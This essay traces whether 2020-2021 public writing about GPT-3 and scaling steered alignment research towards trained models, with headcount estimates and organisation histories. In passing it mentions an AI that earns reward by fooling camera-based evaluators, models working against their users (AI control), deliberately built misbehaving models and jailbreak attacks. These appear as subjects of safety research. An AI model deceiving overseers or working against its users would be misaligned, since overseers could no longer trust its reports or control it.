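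The LessWrong curator who promoted Jones's post had worried about the same risk and decided it was small. The view was already fairly common in machine learning, and the post had spread to other sites. Promotion would mostly send it to people concerned about safety, who could coordinate better if they all knew the arguments. The curator also expected the next post on the subject to say less about safety.

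In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern doubted that GPT-3 would lead many organisations to change their research philosophy, let alone start an "arms race", because the idea was so unpopular and so difficult to prove in advance. This is reassuring about companies, but the same obstacles make the essay less likely to persuade theorists. Theorists might still be easier to persuade, since a theorist risks a few years of work and a company risks a billion dollars. But persuading a single company is enough to speed up the race, whereas redirecting alignment research requires persuading many researchers.

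The companies did not react as fast as Jones had feared. Nine months later, nobody had announced a model trained with anything close to 100 times GPT-3's compute, and Jones considered the post rather shrill. Two years after the post appeared, a commenter in the same thread wrote that DeepMind and Google Brain had both moved enormously towards scaling. By then, according to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), scaling had been too successful for anyone to stop it early on. That success gave the companies a strong reason to pursue scaling whether or not they had read the essays.

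Not everyone was willing to take the risk. *just pivot to ai the secret is out* describes favouring cool AI projects only once the secret seemed to be out, after earlier thinking that any such project might convince still more people of the scaling hypothesis.

### The exchange of October 2021

Jessica Taylor, the critic of short timelines, also faced pressure to keep quiet while she was at MIRI (2015 to 2017). She wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021; CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a related nonprofit) that she had wanted to publish a blog post estimating when people would develop AI. Others discouraged her, arguing that a real conversation about this among rationalists, the community around LessWrong, would make AI come sooner.

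Her post started an argument about whether this worry made sense. One commenter asked whether anybody really believed it. The commenter thought that discussion of timelines among rationalists and alignment researchers would almost certainly have a negligible effect on when AGI arrived, but that alignment researchers badly needed to reason well about timelines.

Another commenter thought that talk of short timelines had probably had some influence on research into scaling laws, which had in turn encouraged OpenAI to scale aggressively and sped up progress by a decent amount. This influence seemed plausible because the community was so close to some of the leading labs. Such talk could still speed up progress in 2021, since most AI companies were not yet taking scaling seriously. The commenter still judged that the benefits of open discussion were greater, but didn't think the opposite conclusion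 was crazy.

A third participant thought that saying timelines are short is harmless, but that saying they are short because a particular method will lead to AGI may not be. This is especially so if the method is obscure, or if it is well known but not widely accepted and the post contains new evidence or good new arguments for it. The commenter gave the scaling hypothesis as an example of a method that was known but not accepted. However, a company leader who was still unconvinced after GPT-2, GPT-3 and everything that Gwern and OpenAI had written was unlikely to change course because of one more LessWrong post repeating the same arguments.

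This distinction is a problem for the redirection argument. Saying only that AGI is coming soon gives a theorist no reason to study neural networks. The claim about how AGI will be built gives one, but a company could use that claim too. New evidence makes the claim more persuasive to both theorists and companies, and a post with nothing new is safe largely because it will change few minds.

A few private conversations could have reached most of the theorists and the largest funders without informing any company. The advantage of publishing is that it can also recruit students who have not yet heard of the field, and who need the least persuading to work on prosaic AI.

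### How much delay is a researcher worth?

One can compare the benefit with the harm by measuring both in years of research. The numbers here are again invented. If public writing moves 20 people into prosaic alignment, and each works on it for three years before AGI arrives, the gain is 60 researcher-years.

Now suppose the same writing makes AGI arrive one month earlier. The field loses its last month of work, when it is presumably at its largest. If 300 people are working on alignment by then, the loss is 300 divided by 12, or 25 researcher-years, and the writing was worthwhile. If there are 3,000, the loss is 250 researcher-years, more than four times the gain. With a one-month speed-up, the loss equals the gain when the field has 720 people. With 3,000 people, a speed-up of about a week would cancel the benefit.

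The figure of 60 is right only for people who would otherwise have done nothing useful for alignment, so it is too high for converted theorists. With the earlier values of *k* = 0.6 and *t* = 0.2, and assuming that AGI is prosaic, each conversion adds 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 units a year. Twenty conversions then add 24 researcher-years over three years, slightly less than one lost month takes away even in the small field.

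The speed-up might not happen. If the chance of losing that month is one in ten, the expected loss in the large field falls from 250 researcher-years to 25. Early work may also be worth more per hour because fewer people are doing it, as Christiano argued, although researchers in the final month could experiment on systems much closer to AGI.

A speed-up may also have a benefit that the calculation leaves out. The overhang in Jones's title is a situation in which people could have built transformative AI for some time but nobody has realised it. When somebody finally builds it, the system is far more capable than anyone expected. If companies start scaling earlier, AI arrives sooner, but the jump in capability may be smaller.

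The commenter who thought that talk of short timelines had sped up progress by a decent amount did not give a figure. If the speedup was three months, and the field has 3,000 people at the end, it loses 750 researcher-years. Making up for that would take 250 additional people working for three years each. That is many times the size of MIRI's research team, so almost all of them would have to be recruits.

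## Why did writers speak openly in 2020 and 2021?

The people who wrote about GPT-3 in 2020 and 2021 gave various reasons for doing so, both then and later, and many had little to do with alignment researchers or their funders. Someone can redirect a field without meaning to, so the case for publicizing scaling does not explain why anyone did it.

### Gwern's quarrel with the experts

*The Scaling Hypothesis* began as commentary on GPT-3 in Gwern's monthly newsletter, whose mailing list had just reached its provider's limit of 5,000 subscribers. In *May 2020 News* (2020), the commentary appeared alongside links about genetics, sanitation and slime moulds, and a selection of My Little Pony fan music. Gwern was writing for curious general readers and made no appeal to safety researchers. Some safety researchers could have seen the newsletter through a LessWrong link post, *May Gwern.net newsletter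 (w/ GPT-3 commentary)*, but the comments there are about the website's dark mode and how to start a blog.

Gwern said he wrote at such length because hardly anyone had noticed GPT-3. OpenAI had released the paper without a blog post or a press campaign, and the few public reactions were mostly dismissive. Immediately after the release, nostalgebraist (2020) called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2". Gwern agreed with the description but thought it was why the result mattered. GPT-3 used a design from 2018 and was trained in the simplest way on text from the web, yet it had picked up abilities that nobody had built into it. Gwern had expected the gains from size to be fading by 100 billion parameters, and he wrote that he had been wrong and the believers in scaling had been right.

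In a footnote, he made a rough estimate of how much further scaling would have to go. He guessed from a few scattered benchmarks that GPT-3's loss was about twice a person's, which would put a person at about 0.86. Setting the scaling law equal to that,

2.57 × (3,640 × *x*)^(−0.048) = 0.86

gives an *x* of about 2.2 million. A model that predicted text as well as people do would therefore need about 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. If the compute in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, someone could train such a model by about 2027. If developers instead waited for costs to halve every 16 months, a model that would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020 would cost about $1 billion in 2038. Gwern called the extrapolation irresponsible and noted that most people expected the first trend to break down. Even so, 2038 is 23 years earlier than the date by which machine-learning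 researchers, in the 2016 survey, gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task. The dates are not strictly comparable, because a model could match people at predicting text and still fail at other work.

He wrote most harshly about experts who had been reassuring the public. He said that they had no account of how AI progresses, had not foreseen GPT-3 and did not learn from their failed predictions. He compared their tone to that of a 1940 *Scientific American* article that told readers not to worry about an atomic bomb. He concluded that their comments on AI risk were meaningless, because they would say the same things whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. For example, if experts would reassure the public 90% of the time whether or not scaling leads to AGI, someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that it does has no reason to change that estimate after hearing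 them.

This could have mattered to the safety field, where AI Impacts had helped to survey such experts about when AGI might arrive, but Gwern did not make the connection. His argument also only removes a reason to doubt the scaling hypothesis, without showing that it is true. He admitted that, as far as he knew, nobody had predicted what GPT-3 could do and nobody could say what its successors would do. He credited early believers whose forecasts had held up well, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, but people who made equally bold forecasts and were wrong are easier to forget.

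The essay quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that the one secret about the atomic bomb that might have been kept was that it was possible. So Gwern had at least come across the idea that knowing something can be done is dangerous in itself. His doubt that GPT-3 would start an arms race is weaker evidence of his thinking in May 2020. The same sentence mentions people trying the model through OpenAI's limited public access, which began later, so he must have added or revised it after publication. The essay now has an editor's note from October 2025, "Roughly, yes," next to its question about whether such a race would start.

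An appendix that Gwern wrote in 2022 or later discusses a safety strategy of removing text about people pursuing goals from the training data, in the hope of getting a model that is only a tool. Gwern thought this could fail because predicting something often takes the least computation if you treat it as though it had goals. For example, you can work out where a river will go by asking which route takes it downhill, without simulating the water. A network that learns many shortcuts like this might become able to pursue goals itself. Gwern said he had no solution, and he did not call for research to find one.

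Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, first posted on Reddit in May 2022, is mostly about the previous two years of progress and what to expect from the next two. In one forecast relevant to safety research, he expected the largest vision models to stop being fooled by slightly altered images, with no need for many more papers on the problem. That would give researchers a reason to leave that prosaic subject. He later marked the forecast as unproven.

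He came closest to a warning in a July 2020 LessWrong comment, where he asked why nearly everyone outside a small group of believers had been wrong about scaling, and how to avoid spending the next decade "being surprised in potentially very bad ways". That makes danger a reason to speak openly, but he was talking about everyone who had misjudged the technology, not safety researchers in particular.

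In his August 2024 *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Branwen gave a simpler reason, which was anger at complaints about GPT-3. He had treated the model as a crucial test, because if scaling were bogus, such a large increase in size should have produced nothing impressive. The chart of few-shot learning convinced him that scaling was real. Then he saw people on Twitter complaining that GPT-3 did not even beat the best existing systems, which he said "made me so angry I had to write all this up". He mentioned AI risk only as one of the interests that had led him to follow Legg's forecasts years earlier.

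Gwern also thought other people had missed the trend because many had not read the earlier results on scaling, and many believed that clever algorithms matter more than computing power. He partly blamed research papers for presenting a neat story about an insight and leaving out the trial and error behind it. He was talking about people who wrote about AI in general, though an agent foundations researcher could have taken this as a criticism of theory.

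People's memories of their own motives are not very reliable after four years. But Gwern's recollection that he wrote out of anger fits the essay's tone, and he said in the same interview that much of his motivation to write comes from arguing with people online. He also seems unlikely to have invented anger as a motive, since it isn't particularly flattering.

### orthonormal's appeal for support

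The pseudonymous writer orthonormal made a much more direct appeal in *Developmental Stages of GPTs*, a LessWrong post published on 26 July 2020. Before GPT-3, orthonormal had thought transformative AI might be one or two conceptual breakthroughs away. The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggested that it might need none. orthonormal compared larger models to children who gain new abilities at each stage of development, and thought a moderate number of further stages might be enough, so a GPT-6 or GPT-7 could be transformative.

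orthonormal called it "an essential time to support projects" that could work for an AGI of this kind, and named three candidates. Two were debate and iterated amplification, which researchers at OpenAI had already tested on small problems. The third was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an approach from CHAI's researchers in which a machine starts out uncertain about what a person wants and learns it while working with that person.

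orthonormal's own expectations had changed in the way the redirection argument requires. orthonormal now expected a different kind of AGI, and expected it sooner, and drew a conclusion about what to fund. But all three methods were older than GPT-3, so orthonormal was asking for more support for existing research. orthonormal also continued to support MIRI and did not ask theorists to abandon their work. That matters less for a donor with a fixed budget, who has to give less to something else in order to fund debate. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy made a more detailed proposal for research on current models.

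### Jones's post and the comments under it

orthonormal had found some consolation in the thought that early progress at least makes a hardware overhang less likely. Jones quoted this at the start of *Are we in an AI overhang?* and replied that the overhang might already exist. The post is about investment, and much of it examines whether anything other than money would stop a company from training a model 100 or 1,000 times larger than GPT-3.

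Data did not look like a serious obstacle. Jones estimated that a model with 1,000 times the compute would need about 10 trillion tokens, and the world's 130 million books contain more words than that. Chips were harder to get. GPT-3 had used hardware worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so a project 100 times larger would take about a quarter's supply if it used the same chips for the same length of time. Connecting 500,000 chips might also be much harder than connecting 500, and Jones was unsure whether this would delay companies.

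Jones then considered what would happen after a thousandfold increase. If the resulting model was clearly better than people at a wide range of paid work, investment would keep growing, perhaps until the largest models took up a substantial share of the world's economic output. If it was not, progress would hopefully slow down and everyone could relax. Jones reported writing the post out of worry about how soon this might happen. The post gives no advice to alignment researchers.

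Jones, a reader, made the remark about safety research in the comments, during a discussion of why Google had not built its own GPT-3. After Gwern explained the companies' lack of interest, Jones pasted in Gwern's comment about being surprised. Jones wrote that the two comments together brought to mind failed theories in physics, which one person with a major past success can keep alive long after the evidence has turned against them. Jones then said that much of the safety field's work would help make "a hypothetical kind of AI" safe, extending to safety researchers a criticism that Gwern had made of companies and experts.

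Jones, who soon changed careers to work on safety, was cautious about saying this. Jones's diary first mentioned anxiety about AI on 3 June 2020, in an entry that linked to Gwern's May newsletter. Another outsider had a similar impression. *Is the work on AI alignment relevant to GPT?*, a LessWrong question from someone who did not follow alignment in any depth, described a "striking disconnect" between alignment concepts and systems like GPT-3. It compared some safety work to ancient Greek philosophers speculating about the gods without ever imagining anything as alien as Moloch. Newcomers like these could question the older research more easily because they had invested nothing in it, but they also knew less about why people were doing it. MIRI's researchers, for instance, had specific reasons for thinking that nobody could align a trained network.

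The LessWrong curator who promoted Jones's post was thinking more directly about people in the safety field. The curator judged the post's information hazard small because its view was already common. Holding it back, the curator thought, would hinder the people most concerned about safety, since its arguments were relevant to their work. This is close to the redirection argument, although the main benefit the curator described was better coordination.

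A post can be too familiar to do harm and still be worth promoting, because coordination depends on what people know about each other's beliefs. Ten researchers may each suspect that scaling will work but assume that the other nine disagree, so none of them proposes a joint plan. A post that all ten know the others have read can fix this without changing anyone's view of AI. Another commenter had a similar reason for asking people with very short timelines to write more. Many engineers who trained large models seemed to expect AGI within five to ten years, but LessWrong had little discussion of that view. The same effect could occur inside a company, where managers have to convince each other before they commit a billion dollars, so coordination does not only benefit safety.

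### EleutherAI's case for releasing a model

Some people tried to make large models available as well as write about them. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as a chat server for volunteers who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 in the open. According to the group's retrospective, *EleutherAI* (2022), most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, Leahy argued that such models would become cheap and common whatever the group did. He thought the group could have the most influence by letting academics and others with few resources study the models, and by doing its own safety research.

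EleutherAI explained its reasoning more fully in 2021, in *Why Release a Large Language Model*. The group took very seriously the possibility that the first transformative AI would be a scaled-up version of existing models, with no radically new scientific insight. In that case, some important safety research would require large trained models. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, requires access to the model itself, but OpenAI let outsiders use GPT-3 only through its own servers. Some abilities worth studying, such as few-shot learning, also become noticeable only in large models.

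GPT-3 already existed and had not caused a catastrophe, so EleutherAI was confident that models of that size were not dangerous enough to end the world. Researchers could therefore study them before much more powerful ones arrived. The group would not have released a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might be capable of.

EleutherAI also argued that keeping the model private would prevent very little harm. It estimated that more than 99% of the damage was done when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build. It expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm, and thought it futile to try to keep the technology from them. It saw language models as only the latest tool for misleading people, like a "Photoshop for text", and thought that studying these deceptive uses would do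 more good than restricting access.

The percentages were guesses, and the evidence that others were catching up was weaker than it looked. One of the six models that EleutherAI listed, Microsoft's Turing-NLG, was older than GPT-3 and had a tenth as many parameters (17 billion). The argument about the GPT-3 paper also gives a reason not to publicize scaling. If most of the danger came from people learning that large models work, a persuasive essay about scaling might add a lot of danger, even though releasing another model would add little.

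EleutherAI's models were also much smaller than GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. GPT-J, released in 2021, had 6 billion, and GPT-NeoX-20B, released in early 2022, had 20 billion. OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter model had been unreliable even at two-digit sums, so researchers could not count on finding GPT-3's abilities in GPT-J. They could still use these models to study how a trained network works internally.

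Some researchers may already expect AGI to be prosaic but have no suitable system to study. An open model can give them one, which essays cannot do. With access to it, they would keep more of their productivity after switching to work on prosaic AI, so switching would be worthwhile even at a lower probability of prosaic AGI. This might persuade researchers who had found the scaling argument almost convincing enough to switch.

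EleutherAI published this case about a year after it began the project, in response to people who had repeatedly raised safety concerns, so the case was partly a defence of a decision the group had already made. Later accounts give several motives. The 2022 retrospective describes a wish to make such a model available for public use and scrutiny, so that its dangers would not be "hidden behind closed doors". In a statement to the US Senate, Stella Biderman emphasised that OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-3 had held back innovation and research on the model's abilities, limitations and biases. Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI*, an interview with Leahy, describes the project's origin as a pandemic hobby. These motives are compatible, and a large group of volunteers probably had all of them. Leahy later co-founded Conjecture, a company that decided not to publish its models by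 default.

### Kokotajlo's forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote about scaling mainly as a forecasting problem. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (March 2021), he asked what people could build with a trillion times (12 orders of magnitude, or "OOMs") more computing power but no major new ideas. One of his examples was an enormous language model that works through problems by consulting many copies of itself, as in Christiano's amplification. If a trillionfold increase would very probably be enough for transformative AI, a much smaller one might be enough too, and companies could reach that sooner. He wanted people who were estimating timelines to take short ones more seriously.

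*What 2026 Looks Like* (August 2021) is a year-by-year story in which companies build and sell ever larger language models. Kokotajlo explained that most serious discussion of the future was very abstract, and that writing a concrete history can reveal things that abstract arguments miss. He hoped others would write rival stories.

Both forecasts are relevant to researchers' choice of subject, though neither includes a call to change it. A reader convinced by them would expect powerful AI to resemble GPT-3 and would have a reason to study systems like it. In the 2025 part of Kokotajlo's story, alignment researchers ask language models questions, such as whether bigger versions of them would kill people. He predicted that prosaic alignment would happen but didn't argue that more people should do it.

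### How explicit was the motive?

The table shows whether each writer said that one reason they spoke or acted was to encourage more safety research on systems like GPT-3. "Implied" means the writer connected scaling with safety research but did not ask for a change.

| Writer | Main reason given | Redirecting safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Gwern | People were ignoring or dismissing GPT-3, which made him angry | Absent |
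| orthonormal | Transformative AI might need no further breakthroughs | Explicit |
| Jones | Companies might soon build far larger models | Absent from the post, implied in a comment |
| LessWrong's curator | Open discussion would help people coordinate | Implied |
| EleutherAI | Safety researchers needed access to large models | Explicit |
| Kokotajlo | Concrete scenarios would improve forecasts | Implied |

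Gwern may still have had a motive he didn't state. He had been interested in AI risk for years and may have thought the relevance to alignment was too obvious to mention. Some people in the community also discouraged public discussion of timelines, as Taylor had found at MIRI, so a writer who hoped to influence safety researchers might have preferred not to say so. But by 2024 Gwern could easily have said that he had been trying to steer the field towards language models, and he talked instead about people being wrong on Twitter.

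## Did alignment researchers change what they worked on?

Work on trained models came to dominate alignment research between 2020 and 2025, mainly because hundreds of people joined the field and chose that kind of work. Only a few theorists seem to have switched to it. The prosaic share can also rise when theorists leave for something else altogether, which is largely what happened at MIRI.

### How fast the field grew

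In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), Stephen McAleese counted about 300 people doing technical safety research and about 100 doing other safety work, such as policy. He listed every organisation he could find and estimated its full-time researchers from staff pages, publications and conversations with people who worked there. He added about 80 independent researchers, trainees and academics elsewhere by looking up everyone who had recently posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research.

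McAleese also collected earlier estimates of about 50 technical researchers in 2020 and fewer than 100 in 2021. Taken at face value, the 2020 figure and his own estimate for 2022 imply that the field grew sixfold in two years. But the 2020 figure comes from a news article and the 2021 figure from a presentation, and it is unclear whether either source used his definition. Other estimates for 2022 ranged from 100 to 200, and he acknowledged that his might be higher because he had included more organisations. Benjamin Todd is the only person who estimated the size of the field in both an earlier year and 2022, giving about 30 researchers in 2017 and about 100 in 2022. That is still fast growth, but much slower than sixfold in two years.

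McAleese repeated the count in September 2025 and found about 620 technical researchers at 68 active organisations. Adding up his list by subject gives about 120 people in interpretability, 100 in evaluations (tests of what a model can or will do) and 80 in other work on the safety of language models. Most of the rest worked at organisations whose mixed programmes were also largely experimental. Only eight people worked at organisations he classed under agent foundations.

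The 2025 list overcounts in some places and undercounts in others. One organisation appears twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. A researcher at CHAI, the Berkeley centre, said it had about 18 technical staff rather than the 10 listed, and that several Chinese groups were missing. The list also omits most independent researchers, whom the 2022 count had included. Theorists are especially likely to be independent, so the count of eight is probably too low.

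McAleese's growth curves can't show when researchers changed what they worked on. For the 2022 version, he assumed each organisation had grown steadily from zero since its founding. An organisation that doubled its staff just after GPT-3 would look the same on that curve as one that had hired steadily for years.

### What the field published and studied

The share of researchers working on each subject is harder to estimate than the total number, because most surveys of the field had another purpose. The pseudonymous writer Larks reviewed the year's safety research annually from 2016 to 2021 to help donors choose between organisations. The 2020 edition covered December 2019 to November 2020 and compared each organisation's papers with its budget. Grouping the work by organisation shows what a donation to MIRI or CHAI might buy, but not how many people worked on each subject. The reviews were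 more thorough than most, and a newsletter writer who covered technical alignment called them a "stark demonstration" of how much work the newsletter had missed.

In 2022, Jan Kirchner and colleagues compiled a machine-readable collection of alignment texts and analysed it statistically to find the main research directions, instead of choosing categories beforehand. According to McAleese, they found that output had grown from fewer than 20 preprints and Alignment Forum posts in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, with posts growing much faster than preprints. Part of this growth comes from researchers having a new place to publish, since the forum opened only in 2018. Counting texts also gives a short post the same weight as a year-long experiment, which favours people who write often.

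The best evidence on agendas comes from a series of yearly catalogues. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) lists each line of research with its main people and a guess at how many work on it full-time. Each entry took about an hour. Entries in the next edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), took about two hours each. According to its *Methodology* page, the team collected more than 3,000 links, used a language model to filter and sort them, and then reviewed the results by hand. About 800 links remained, compared with 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The team attributed the increase to both a growing field and a more thorough search, and estimated that the field was growing by about 20% a year.

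The largest category in both editions is "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on judgements of its output. The 2024 review avoided the term "prosaic alignment" because the people doing this work might not accept the label. It estimated that the category had more than 1,000 people, while the 2025 edition estimated more than 500 "in some sense". The number probably did not halve, since most of these people work on the teams that turn a raw language model into a product, and it is unclear how many of them count as safety researchers.

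The theory sections list much smaller groups, most of them estimated at one to ten people. The 2025 estimates add up to between 14 and 73 people. The 2024 estimates add up to about 13 to 76, leaving out research on cooperation and one agenda that had turned experimental. Some people appear under more than one entry, and "agent foundations" has no estimate in 2025. The ranges are so wide that theory could have doubled or halved in a year without these totals showing it.

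| Count | Technical safety researchers | Theory of all kinds | Largest category of work on trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article, 2020 | about 50 | no figure | no figure |
| McAleese, 2022 | about 300 | no figure | no figure |
| *Shallow review*, 2024 | no total | 13 to 76 | more than 1,000 (iterative alignment) |
| McAleese, 2025 | about 620 | 12 | about 120 (interpretability) |
| Arb Research, 2025 | no total | 14 to 73 | more than 500 (iterative alignment) |

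McAleese's 12 theorists are the eight in agent foundations and four at the Alignment Research Center, which studies trained networks mathematically. The last column differs so much because McAleese counted only 15 people at OpenAI and 40 at Anthropic, while the catalogues included everyone who trains models to behave well. Theory is a small part of the total under either definition.

Theory makes up a larger share of publications than of researchers. The theory entries in the 2025 catalogue contain 65 of its roughly 800 links, or about 8%, while theorists are about 2% of researchers by McAleese's figures. Someone who judges the field by the Alignment Forum, where many theorists post, will therefore overestimate how common theory is. The catalogue also omits work that companies keep private, so it probably understates the prosaic share.

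### Newcomers changed the proportions

Agent foundations' share of the field could have fallen sharply even if few researchers changed what they worked on. Suppose the field had 50 researchers in 2020 and MIRI's research team of about 16 was the whole of agent foundations, or 32% of the field. If all 16 had continued and every newcomer had worked on something else, they would have made up 2.6% of the 620 researchers in 2025. With only eight left, the share is 1.3%.

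Without newcomers, losing half the theorists would have had a much smaller effect. Agent foundations would still have made up 16% of the field if those eight theorists had switched to prosaic work, or 19% if they had left the field. The starting figures are rough, and some of MIRI's 16 wrote software instead of proving theorems, but no plausible correction would reverse the result. Recruitment alone could have caused nearly all of the fall in theory's share.

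The small size of the field in 2020 also limits how many existing researchers could have changed what they worked on. Even if everyone in the field in 2020 was still there in 2025, at least 570 of the 620 researchers in 2025 had arrived later. Using the 2021 estimate of just under 100 lowers that number to just over 520. McAleese's list shows that about four fifths of the researchers in 2025 worked at organisations that began in 2020 or later, although some of those organisations had experienced founders.

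Training programmes were one way into the field. MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers, had about 31 fellows in the summer of 2022, according to a comment under McAleese's post. That was about twice the size of MIRI's research team. Not all the fellows went into prosaic work, and John Wentworth, a theorist, was among the mentors. Theory attracted far fewer recruits than prosaic work, though two of the three agent foundations organisations active in 2025 had started in 2022 or later.

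Policy and other non-technical safety work grew even faster than technical work, from about 100 people in 2022 to about 500 in 2025. Technical researchers' share of the field fell from three quarters to a little over half. The non-technical figures are less reliable. A Cambridge researcher pointed out that only about a quarter of the 25 people listed at one centre worked on the relevant risks. Still, a person who left theory after 2020 had options besides prosaic alignment.

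### Three organisations that began in 2021

Three of the organisations that took on these recruits started in 2021, the year after GPT-3. The largest is Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI. They included Dario and Daniela Amodei, as well as Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, who were lead authors on the papers about scaling laws and GPT-3. The company planned to train models close to the best available and use them to study how methods such as human feedback succeed and fail. Its early work also included interpretability and a language model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. The founders had produced much of the evidence on scaling, so they did not need to learn about it from an essay.

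Nate Thomas, Buck Shlegeris and others founded the nonprofit Redwood Research. Its first large project was to train a language model to continue stories without ever describing an injury. The team searched for prompts that made the model fail and trained it on those failures. They wanted to learn how reliable such training could become, since a very powerful system might do terrible damage by failing once. Redwood later turned to AI control, the study of how to safely get useful work from a model that may be working against its users.

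Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in April 2021, after leaving OpenAI, and a year later it had three researchers. ARC's first agenda was to get a model to report what it knows. In one example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief replaces the diamond with a picture, the footage still looks fine, and people who judge the AI by it will reward the AI even though the diamond was stolen. ARC wanted a training method that would make the AI report that the diamond is gone. The problem is part of prosaic alignment in Christiano's sense because the AI is an ordinary trained network, but ARC worked on it mostly with thought experiments and proofs.

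By McAleese's count, Anthropic had about 40 technical safety researchers by 2025, Redwood had 10 and ARC had four. ARC's team for testing dangerous abilities had become a separate organisation, METR, which had 31. The growth was therefore mostly in experiments and testing, even at ARC, which had begun with theory.

Prosaic teams did not always last. OpenAI's team for supervising systems more capable than people had perhaps 5 to 10 members before the company expanded it to about 20 in 2023, under the name Superalignment. Arb Research notes that by 2025 the team had no named successor. Prosaic work had grown to a much larger share of the safety field, but Arb puts safety staff at less than 5% of the workforce in each of five leading companies.

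### Who switched?

Headcounts do not track individuals, so the evidence on whether researchers switched comes from individual careers. The best example is Alex Turner, who commented on Jones's article as TurnTrout, listing four reasons a researcher might not switch. At the time, Turner was proving theorems about when ideal agents would seek power. By spring 2022 he was on Team Shard, which had four to six people, according to *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022). The group studied how reinforcement learning and human development produce values, and hoped to turn the patterns into quantitative rules. The 2024 *Shallow review* describes the work that grew out of this agenda as mostly experimental machine learning. In 2025 Turner was at Google DeepMind, steering its Gemini language models by changing the signals inside the network.

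Stuart Armstrong made a similar shift. His 2018 work on inferring people's goals was theoretical. He co-founded Aligned AI in 2022, and by 2025 he was the lead author of a paper on defending language models against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules. The paper addresses an attack that tries many versions of a forbidden request until one succeeds.

Evan Hubinger changed employers, but his opinions changed less. He was at MIRI in 2021, and by 2025 he was leading a team at Anthropic that tests whether alignment methods fail, partly by creating misbehaving models on purpose. But his 2019 paper was already about trained systems, and he thought prosaic alignment was possible while he was still at MIRI. Shlegeris had also worked at MIRI before Redwood. MIRI thus lost people to prosaic organisations, but Hubinger, at least, had never shared its view that trained networks were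 hopeless, so he did not have to give up that view to make the move.

After helping to develop training from human feedback at OpenAI, Christiano instead moved toward theory. He began working on what ARC calls heuristic arguments, which aim to explain mathematically why a network behaves as it does and to predict when an unfamiliar input will make it act dangerously. Testing the network on many inputs is a poor way to find behaviour that occurs once in a billion cases. Treating all theory as the opposite of prosaic alignment would mean classifying Christiano, the best-known advocate of prosaic alignment, as having left it.

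Several of MIRI's leading theorists never switched. Arb Research's catalogue shows that Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat were still publishing on abstract questions about agents and concepts in 2025. Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, who both began before GPT-3, were also continuing their research programmes. The list covers only people who still publish, so it leaves out anyone who quietly stopped, but it suggests that people who had committed to theory before 2020 mostly kept doing it.

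### How researchers saw the field in 2021 and 2023

In November 2021, an alignment researcher wrote in a comment on a published discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky that almost nobody outside the core of MIRI thought prosaic alignment was impossible. The commenter said every other researcher they knew thought it was possible, though perhaps very hard. They complained that MIRI had never given a good argument for its view, and thought people took that view seriously mostly because MIRI had founded the field.

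One participant objected that it was far too strong to call the debate one-sided, since by that standard the debate over whether alignment is a problem at all would also be one-sided, with most machine-learning researchers on the other side. The same participant compared Yudkowsky to someone trying to cure ageing who keeps meeting people with cancer treatments that might work but wouldn't cure ageing. Others pointed out that Yudkowsky thought people would almost certainly fail to achieve prosaic alignment in time, not that it was impossible. Achieving it in time depends on competence and coordination as well as theory.

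The original commenter later added that these were impressions, written in frustration. The exchange is still useful evidence that MIRI's pessimism was a minority view among active alignment researchers by November 2021. It does not show that opinion had changed since GPT-3, because researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and CHAI had been working on learned systems for years. Researchers can also think prosaic alignment is possible without working on it.

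In March 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote that there were about 300 alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning in general. He said many of the 300 were doing theory with little connection to real models. OpenAI had about 400 employees, of whom around seven worked on how to align systems more capable than their supervisors. Aschenbrenner thought hardly anyone was working on that problem directly.

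The figure of 300 was McAleese's, so it does not independently confirm the count. The complaint about theory is Aschenbrenner's own, and it is surprising if prosaic work had already taken over. Part of the explanation is that he counted ARC's mathematics as theory, although it concerns trained networks. McAleese's 2022 total also included about 80 people outside his listed organisations, and he had found many of them on the Alignment Forum, where theory was prominent. Aschenbrenner wanted experiments on current models from which researchers could also learn about much more capable ones. A lot of prosaic work failed that standard too, and he was unimpressed by methods that worked only while people could still judge a model's answers.

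His description suggests that the shift to experimental work was gradual. Almost three years after GPT-3, a well-informed observer could still see theory as a large part of alignment research. Many of the organisations that made the field heavily experimental by 2025 were then new or did not yet exist. According to McAleese's list, the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and METR all date from 2023, and together they had about 100 researchers two years later.

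### MIRI after 2020

MIRI made a large research push in 2020 and 2021, but it did not respond to GPT-3 by taking up prosaic alignment. A MIRI employee later described the push as an ambitious project with many people and a speculative idea. The employee still thought it had been the right bet, but said it had produced essentially nothing, and was much prouder of the agent foundations team, whose ideas had spread widely in discussions of agency.

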